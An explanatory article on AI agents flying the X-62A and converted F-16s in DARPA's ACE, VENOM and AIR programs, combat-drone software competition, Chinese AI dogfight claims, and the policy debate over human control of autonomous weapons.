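AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights from December 1 to 16, 2022. Two programs shared the flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory's agents fought beyond visual range, while ACE's agents dogfought. All the opponents were simulated, so there was no risk of colliding with one. Engineers could swap one program's software for the other's in minutes, and pilots sometimes completed tests for both within hours.

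The agents had to stay inside real airspace boundaries while maneuvering. Hefron said the ACE flights varied the starting conditions, opponents and simulated weapons. In Popular Science's *Why DARPA put AI at the controls of a fighter jet*, he said they were the first flights in which an AI controlled a fighter jet in within-visual-range maneuvering.

Hefron reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said were to be expected. DARPA's announcement did not describe the differences or their size, so it is unclear how far Javorsek's worry about simulator quirks came true, although the differences were evidently small enough for testing to continue. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told the Associated Press that until an agent actually flies, "it's all guesswork". The X-62A's operators put flight data back into the simulator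 so that the agents could learn from it.

Getting to a flight was slow, although changes between flights were quick. Search describes a progression from software simulation to simulation with the aircraft's hardware, and then to the air. This process took months of planning and involved dozens of organizations. The MIT team had its network flying within six months of starting, but Search says that training in ACE could take years and that schedules often forced teams to give up exploring other algorithms.

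### Dogfights with a crewed F-16, September 2023

In September 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive maneuvers, then flew offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the dogfights the following April as the first of their kind.

Kohler reports that the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. This is probably their closing speed, with each jet flying at about 600. At that rate they would cover 2,000 feet in just over a second. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gave the speed as Mach 2, which is roughly an F-16's top speed at high altitude and unlikely in a dogfight.

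The agents now had to follow rules that keep pilots safe. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Heron's agent, which attacked head-on, had not yet learned such rules when it won in 2020. Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ACE's agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but that those simulations had no rules about how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. The team added such rules before the live fights.

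Dogfighting is dangerous for human pilots too, and Colonel James Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's commandant, pointed to dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades. In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), he defined trust in ACE as whether an agent achieves its objectives while complying with well-codified norms. He acknowledged that the agents sometimes behaved differently than the team expected a human to. His definition of trust concerns the agent's conduct, so it is closer to what Taylor calls trustworthiness than to what the Iowa sensors recorded.

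By that standard, the flights went well. The X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight, according to a DARPA video cited in Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, and Hefron said they had not needed to take control in the flights leading up to them. The officials did not reveal how much following the rules reduced the agents' fighting ability.

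They also declined to release a win–loss record, citing national security. Hefron argued that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance of the testing", whose purpose was to find a way to test AI agents safely in air combat. That is fair for a safety test, but without a record the public cannot tell whether the advantage seen in 2020 carried over to a real aircraft. The Associated Press later reported that some versions of the AI on the X-62A were already beating human pilots, but it gave no scores or starting positions. Even a raw count of wins would be hard to interpret without the starting positions, because some of the 2023 fights began with one side at a disadvantage.

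Defense One counted 21 ACE test flights from December 2022 through September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that all 21 took place before the dogfights. A clean record over 21 flights is evidence against frequent failures but only weak evidence against occasional ones. An agent that needed help on an average of one flight in 20 would still have about a 34% chance of completing 21 flights without it.

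Even that calculation makes the record look better than it is, because it assumes that the same agent flew every time. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across the 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. The rapid changes helped the team fix problems, but each version accounted for only part of the total flight time.

Javorsek had made a similar point after leaving ACE, in a presentation to the Federal Aviation Administration. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) cited an estimate that a self-driving car would need 275 million miles of driving to prove itself at least as trustworthy as a human driver. Air combat autonomy had one suitable aircraft at the time, the X-62A, and "very few" flight hours. Javorsek wanted full squadrons of test aircraft, thousands of flight hours, and a count of the hours between disengagements.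 The car figure does not translate directly into flight hours, but the gap was too large for the 2023 flights to close. Valpiani told Breaking Defense that there was still no path to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning.

The live fights came sooner than Esper had forecast. An AI agent was flying a full-size fighter more than a year before 2024, the year he had given, and fighting a crewed one about three months before it. However, Esper had predicted a competition, and ACE held a series of safety tests without a public result. The timing was also close to DARPA's 2021 plan, which had set the first fights with a full-size jet for late 2023. The main advance over that plan was the use of an F-16 instead of a trainer.

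Hefron said a further milestone would be a human and an AI pilot fighting on the same side. That would come closer to DARPA's original aim for ACE.

### Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall's flight

On May 2, 2024, Frank Kendall, the civilian head of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A's front seat at Edwards for about an hour. According to the Associated Press' *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader*, the AI flew him at more than 550 miles per hour and pulled 5 G in its turns. The jet went almost nose to nose with a crewed F-16, coming within 1,000 feet of it, half the closest distance reported from the 2023 fights.

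Kendall could feel how hard the aircraft turned and see how it behaved near another jet, and by riding in it he publicly showed confidence in the program. But he could not learn from one flight how often the agent failed, or how it would handle a situation its designers had not prepared for. Even an agent that needed rescuing on one flight in five would have an 80% chance of getting through a single flight without trouble.

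Johns Hopkins APL said the partners had been running tests since April and that its staff checked the software's safety and training rules before Kendall's flight. This preparation was sensible with a passenger on board, but it made the flight less representative of what an agent would face in combat. The Associated Press reported that there had been only about two dozen similar flights since September 2023. Kendall said after landing that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, although ACE's dogfights used simulated weapons.

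## Test fleets, combat drones and the autonomous-weapons debate

The X-62A was the only fighter that ACE's agents could fly when Kendall flew in it in 2024, and the agents' opponents transmitted their positions. By the end of 2026, an agent had used an infrared sensor to intercept a real aircraft, an AI had flown the first of a small fleet of converted F-16s, and the company that bought Heron had flown its software on a combat drone.

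### A real sensor on the X-62A

In the 2023 dogfights, pods on the two jets exchanged positions and movements over a data link. Hefron said in *Next big challenge for AI dogfighting is keeping track of enemies*, published by TWZ (formerly The War Zone), that ACE had always planned this because it expected perception to be difficult. Hefron stressed that the data contained some noise, while Valpiani, at the same briefing, called it perfect.

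Perception is hardest at close range. A radar in the nose covers only a cone ahead of the aircraft, and a turning opponent soon leaves it. Cameras can cover every direction but do not directly measure the opponent's distance or closing speed.

In April 2026, the X-62A used its own sensor to track a T-38 jet trainer in a test program called HAVE HEAT. The sensor, the Legion Pod, detects the heat of other aircraft. It passed the tracking data to an AI agent, which steered the X-62A into position for an intercept. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights.

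This partly answers the objection that the 2020 agents had won with perfect information, because the agent now acted on measurements that a fighter could make of an uncooperative enemy. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* points out that an infrared sensor also emits nothing that could warn the target and is not affected by radio jamming.

But the pod did the tracking, so the agent still received processed targeting data. A sensor can also track a target more easily in an intercept than in a dogfight, because the target mostly stays in front of the aircraft. Lockheed Martin did not say how many intercepts the agent attempted or whether the T-38's pilot tried to escape.

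Lockheed Martin, the runner-up in 2020, built both the agent and the pod. The company had announced in February 2026 that one of its agents had flown missile-evasion maneuvers on the X-62A, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* says students at the Test Pilot School shaped an agent's training in hours, using billions of simulated missions. Each of PHANG-MAN's policies had taken up to a month to train, though for a different task. The students also commented on software that checks whether an agent behaves in the air as it did in simulation, which was Javorsek's main worry after the 2020 final.

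Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that a parallel program, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators. Such rules could matter for certification, since it may be easier to verify a fixed limit than to predict everything a neural network might do. The X-62's next upgrade will add a radar, which can measure distance directly. The Air Force received more than 30 proposals for X-62 research flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, though it had meant to choose only three scenarios, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

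### The VENOM F-16s

The X-62A is still a single aircraft, and Javorsek had wanted whole squadrons for testing. The Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model program, or VENOM, is moving toward that goal by converting six standard F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. On July 16, 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown one of them.

The conversion kit connects the agent to the jet's flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software. A pilot in the cockpit can flip a switch to change between human and AI control. King writes in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* that the kit includes an automatic throttle, which lets the agent control thrust as well as the control surfaces.

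Engineers also had to make sure that no command from the agent could break the aircraft or injure the pilot. This limits what engineers can learn from VENOM about uncrewed jets, because an agent flying with a person aboard can't use maneuvers that only an empty aircraft could make.

Simulated fights for the program began in 2024, first one against one and later two against two. Engineers could run a scenario 1,000 times and study how the agent's decisions varied. The converted jets began flying in June 2026 with pilots in control, and the first AI-controlled flight followed in July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. On that flight, a test pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took it back to land, Aerospace America reported. DARPA announced no mock combat, so the flight is evidence that the kit works but provides little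 evidence yet of how well the agents fight.

Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and DARPA program manager, told Aerospace America that VENOM's agents would have the same sensors and the same gaps in their knowledge as human pilots. He said all earlier research by DARPA and the Air Force had used some kind of simulation in place of the real experience. That slightly overstates the difference, because the X-62A had used a real sensor against a real aircraft three months before. VENOM's advantage is that several agents will be able to fly at once, in jets much like those in service.

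### Teams of aircraft beyond visual range

VENOM's main user will be Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), a DARPA program that extends ACE's work to several aircraft fighting beyond visual range. AIR dates from November 2022. DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022) reported that DARPA would demonstrate the technology on F-16s first and then move it to drones. Aerospace America reported that DARPA has since invested more than $132 million.

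At these distances, pilots fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see. They rely on sensors, data links and each other, and the enemy tries to deceive all three. An AIR agent may have to decide whether a track on its radar is a fighter or a decoy, and a missile fired at the decoy will not be available for the fighter.

DARPA's *AIR* divides the work into two parts. The first builds fast models of sensors, weapons and opponents that represent uncertainty and improve as more data comes in. The second develops algorithms that let several aircraft act together while conditions change. DARPA says earlier research avoided sensors, larger fights and deception, and this is true of its own trials.

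Valpiani's plan for the flights resembles a human pilot's training. The agents will start with basic fighter maneuvers, then fight one against one, first within visual range and then beyond it. They will then fight two against two, where each agent must also communicate with a wingman, avoid hitting it and agree on who attacks which target. The last stage is four against four, which Valpiani said takes a new pilot perhaps one to two years to master.

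Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI-flown mock dogfights as now routine. Valpiani called AIR's flights "kind of the final step in proving out the technology", but he also said in DARPA's announcement that many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform and whether people could trust it. The second statement seems more accurate, since the flights that could answer those questions had barely begun. Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, who led the 2022 study of pilots' trust, took over AIR from Valpiani and is now responsible for those flights.

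Trimble reports in *EpiSci/PhysicsAI Named First Winner Of DARPA Air Autonomy Program* that EpiSci and PhysicsAI, both competitors in the AlphaDogfight Trials, were the first confirmed contractors. DARPA has declined to say who built the agents for VENOM.

### From Heron to the combat drones

In the months after the AlphaDogfight final, DARPA gave contracts for ACE's dogfighting algorithms to five organizations, including Heron, the winner (DARPA, 2020). In July 2021, Shield AI, a San Diego company that makes software for uncrewed aircraft, announced that it had bought Heron (Shield AI, 2021).

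The best evidence that Heron's technology reached a real fighter is a DefenseScoop (2024) report, written after interviewing Brett Darcey, that the agent on Kendall's flight was "a direct descendant" of the one that won in 2020. Darcey had moved from Heron to Shield AI, so he was in a position to know, but he also had a stake in the connection. "Descendant" could mean anything from a retrained network to a new one built with the same methods.

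Shield AI sells its autonomy software under the name Hivemind. The company says Hivemind has flown on quadcopters, a small reconnaissance drone, a target drone and the F-16. It also credits the AlphaDogfight win to its own AI pilot, although the winner, Heron, was a separate company at the time.

Hivemind has since flown in the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program, through which the Air Force is buying uncrewed jets to fly with its crewed fighters. The program's first two types are Anduril's FQ-44 and General Atomics' FQ-42, whose prototypes have a Y in front of their names. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) reports that Hivemind handled changes to its mission in flight and performed some "initial operational behaviors" over the Mojave Desert, but does not mention dogfighting.

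During the same flight, the ground crew switched from Hivemind to Anduril's competing software, Lattice, which completed the same test points before the aircraft landed, according to Anduril's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026). The other prototype, the YFQ-42A, had flown that month with software from Collins Aerospace, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026). A government-owned standard makes such swaps possible by separating the mission software from the aircraft.

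The Air Force is using the standard to keep suppliers competing. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* names six companies that may supply the software, including Shield AI and Lockheed Martin. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI won additional funding for the first of two six-month contests, and the Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full license fee only if the software meets operators' needs.

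The documented links run from Heron to Shield AI, and from Shield AI separately to the X-62A and the YFQ-44A drone. No public account establishes that the drone carries any part of Heron's dogfighting agent. Chris Graham, an engineer who worked on the X-62A, writes in *Autonomy for the World* that lessons from that aircraft are "already shaping new autonomous platforms". This is plausible, but it is a company's claim of general influence. A more direct transfer may come later, since Valpiani said DARPA plans to hand AIR's agents to the CCA program when AIR ends.

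The drones are arriving later than the Air Force once hoped. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that the Air Force planned a fleet of more than 1,000, with the first in operation by 2028. By August 2026, according to TWZ, the Air Force hoped to begin fielding them by 2030.

### Chinese experiments

When Shield AI bought Heron, it cited Chinese progress as a reason for urgency, saying that China had recently announced an AI that could defeat its best pilots and was "already showing comparable results". Overt Defense's *AlphaDogfight Trial Winner Heron Systems Acquired By Shield AI* (2021) traced the claim to Chinese military-run media, which had reported that air force pilots were training against AI in simulators.

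In June 2021, the state-run Global Times, citing the Chinese military's newspaper, reported that an AI had shot down Fang Guoyu, an experienced pilot, in a simulated fight. Fang said that the AI was easy to beat at first but learned from each encounter and later used his own tactics against him. Heron's agent, by contrast, could not learn during its match. The Chinese report gave no overall score and too little detail about the simulator to support Shield AI's word "comparable".

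A later experiment used real aircraft. In March 2023, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported on a paper by Huang Juntao and colleagues at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center. Two small drones fought each other, one flown by an onboard AI and the other by a person on the ground. The AI gained the upper hand within about 90 seconds. This claim comes from a Chinese journal paper rather than a military newspaper, and it was reported six months before the X-62A's dogfights with a crewed F-16. But a remote pilot cannot feel the aircraft move or look around from a cockpit, and a small drone is much less dangerous to test than a fighter.

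The Global Times report appeared ten months after Heron's win, but the timing alone does not show that the American contest prompted the Chinese work. Influence in the other direction is easier to document, because Shield AI used China's claim to argue for faster U.S. deployment.

### Who decides to fire

The 2020 simulator scored hits automatically and contained no friendly aircraft, so the agents never had to identify a target or decide whether to shoot. The X-62A's intercepts in 2026 ended with the jet in position, and after its February flight Anduril listed weapons integration as remaining work.

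Military officials distinguish between a human in the loop, who must approve each attack, and a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. VENOM's pilots are on the loop, with a switch within reach. The test flights' safety record depends partly on having a pilot aboard, and combat drones will have none. TWZ reports that F-22 pilots are likely to be the first to control the drones from the air, and that the Air Force expects people to remain at least on the loop for the foreseeable future, especially to authorize lethal attacks. Those pilots would have to fly their own aircraft while supervising the drones over a link that an enemy might jam.

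Critics doubt that human supervisors can react fast enough. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted its first policy on autonomous weapons, warned in *Army of None* (2018) that opposing machines could interact too fast for people to step in, as trading programs have done in stock-market crashes. In a dogfight, two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour cross the simulator's 3,000-foot gun range in 1.7 seconds, which leaves almost no time for a person to approve a shot. Starting 40 miles apart, the same jets would take two minutes to meet. Long-range combat can therefore leave more time for judgment, but the supervisor then sees only what the sensors and software show.

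In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air defense systems, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts found that automation had left many operators with little time or information to question what the machine proposed. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries under human supervision mistook a British and an American jet for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The Patriot is a much older technology than a neural network, but the weakness was in the supervision, and better AI piloting software would not remove it.

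Kendall has accepted much of the critics' premise but drawn the opposite conclusion. In December 2023 he said that a force with a human in the loop would lose, because even the best pilot needs tenths of a second to act. After his flight in May 2024, he told the Associated Press that there would always be human oversight when weapons were used. The two statements are compatible if oversight mainly means deciding beforehand what the machine may attack, where and for how long. This is still a form of control, though weaker than approving each shot.

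The January 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The Air Force calls its new drones semi-autonomous, and the directive has a further rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft. If communications are lost, such a weapon may not choose new targets that no operator has selected.

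Defenders also argue that restraint would be dangerous if rivals did not share it. When Shield AI bought Heron, its co-founder Brandon Tseng said that militaries without AI pilots "won't stand a chance". Tseng's company sells AI pilots, and neither the American nor the Chinese results so far come from combat. But the argument does not depend on his being right about today's software, because a government that merely suspects a rival of removing humans from the loop has a reason to do the same. That is also the strongest case for a shared rule.

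Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. The treaty would also limit what other autonomous weapons can target and where and for how long they can be used, and would require human supervision. A drone that attacked only enemy fighters might be legal under those terms if its makers could show that its behavior was predictable. This would be hard to show for agents trained by reinforcement learning, because their most effective tactic in 2020 was one that nobody had programmed.

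On November 21, 2026, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, so it may not be ready until more than a year after the Air Force plans to choose the main software for its first combat drones.
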